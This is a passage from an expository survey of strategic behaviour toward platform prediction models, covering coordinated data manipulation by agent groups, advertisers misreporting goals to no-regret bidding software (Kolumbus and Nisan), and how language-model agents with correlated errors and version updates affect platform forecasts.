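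The benefit of coordination is the difference between what agents get under the best joint strategy and what they get when each acts selfishly. It is zero if agents want exactly what the platform wants, because selfish behaviour already leads to the best outcome. It is also zero if their interests are exactly opposed, for example if the couriers only wanted the predictions to be as wrong as possible. Moving the model would then cost them as much as it gained. Between these extremes, Zhu and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that

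benefit of coordination ≤ Φ² ÷ (2c)

where c measures the curvature of the agents' payoff. The alignment term Φ is large when agents would gain from moving the model away from its selfish equilibrium and their coordinated data would push it in that direction. It also depends on how easily the model moves, since small changes in the data shift a model further in directions where the platform's loss is nearly flat.

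A larger group can do worse. When the group's interests are exactly opposed to the platform's, a small group can alter its data with little effect on the model, but a large one provokes a response that cancels much of the gain. In simulations with real credit records and invented borrower behaviour, participants' average payoff fell as such a group grew. When the group instead wanted to move the model to a particular target, its payoff rose until the group reached the size its strategy was designed for. Beyond that size, the payoff fell because the group pushed the model past the target.

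Coordination can make retraining more stable, because agents who follow a fixed plan do not react to each new model. If half of the agents in the table's first row followed such a plan, the slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The platform's forecasts might then be steady and accurate while the members kept the model in the state the group preferred. A log from before the group formed would contain no sign of the plan, because a courier acting alone had no reason to report 40.

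### Misreporting to one's own software

Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), show that advertisers can often do better by misstating their goals to their bidding software, even though the software is meant to help them. They model the software agents as no-regret learners that play a game repeatedly on behalf of their owners. Each agent adjusts to what the others do, so an owner who misstates its goal can change how its rivals' software behaves.

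Their clearest example has two firms choosing how much to produce. With the figures rescaled to round numbers, the market price is 60 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 30 to make. Each firm enters its cost into its software, and the software settles on the equilibrium output for the reported costs.

| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
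|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 22.5 and 30 | 15 and 7.5 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| 24 and 24 | 12 and 12 | 72 | 72 |

When firm 1 reports a cost of 22.5, its software produces more than it should at the true cost. Firm 2's software reacts by cutting production, which more than makes up for firm 1's loss from overproducing. But firm 2 has the same incentive to misreport. When each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 24 and earn less than if they had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which misreporting leaves both owners better off than honesty would.

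The outputs in a log of this market fit a cost of 24 perfectly, so the regret-based methods would recover the cost that the firms reported, not the true cost of 30. If firm 2 then leaves, firm 1 has no rival left to influence, so it does best by reporting its true cost, and its software produces 15. A model that still assumed a cost of 24 would predict 18. Behaviour models include an explicit goal to make them more reliable when conditions change, but here the stated goal changes too.

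Kolumbus and Nisan report a similar result for auctions from a companion paper. People bidding for themselves in a second-price auction should bid their true value, but owners who bid through no-regret software gain by misreporting their values to it. In a first-price auction, these owners prefer to report truthfully. If a platform switches from one format to the other, the values owners report may therefore change even though their true values haven't.

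These results are theoretical and do not establish how often real advertisers misreport. They assume that the software reaches a known equilibrium and that owners understand the game well enough to exploit it. A platform can look for signs of misreporting by checking whether advertisers revise their stated cost per sale when a rival arrives or the auction format changes. Neither event should usually change an advertiser's true value per sale, although the advertiser may have innocent reasons to revise its target.

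The platform can also exploit bidding software. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) considers an auctioneer that can change the auction format from round to round against bidders who all use no-regret algorithms. It aims to design algorithms that are "strategically robust", which it defines in terms of the auctioneer's expected revenue. If advertisers adopted such software, a platform's model of older no-regret bidders would be outdated.

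### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models receive their goals as written instructions and need not minimise regret, so the results of Kolumbus and Nisan do not automatically apply to them. They should be easier to predict than people in one respect, because a platform that can run the same language model can give it a recorded situation a thousand times and count the responses, while an advertiser's log might contain that situation only once. But the platform usually does not know the owner's instructions, and small differences in their wording may change how the agent responds.

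Such agents may also vary less than people do. In the call-centre study described earlier, language models predicted a more abrupt response to pay than applicants showed. If workers let similar models choose their jobs, the real response might become that abrupt. The study is only weak evidence of this, because its models were predicting people's choices, not acting for them.

Predicting individual agents of this kind well may be less useful if the prediction errors are correlated across agents. Suppose a marketplace predicts the prices of 1,000 sellers. If the errors are independent, the error in the average price has a standard deviation of about 3% of that for a single seller. If the sellers' agents run on the same language model and the prediction errors have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 45%, the same as for five sellers with independent errors. The platform can estimate this correlation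 by comparing its errors for sellers who use the same model with its errors for sellers who use different ones.

An update to the language model could change how all these agents respond on the same day, even if the sellers' goals and the marketplace's rules stay the same. The platform should therefore record which model each agent uses, where it can find out, and treat a new version as a new population. It can hold back all the data from one version to test how well the platform's forecasts carry over to the next. It can also run the new version on recorded situations before sellers adopt it. This would reveal changes in the agents' immediate responses, but not how the market will settle once the agents respond to one another.
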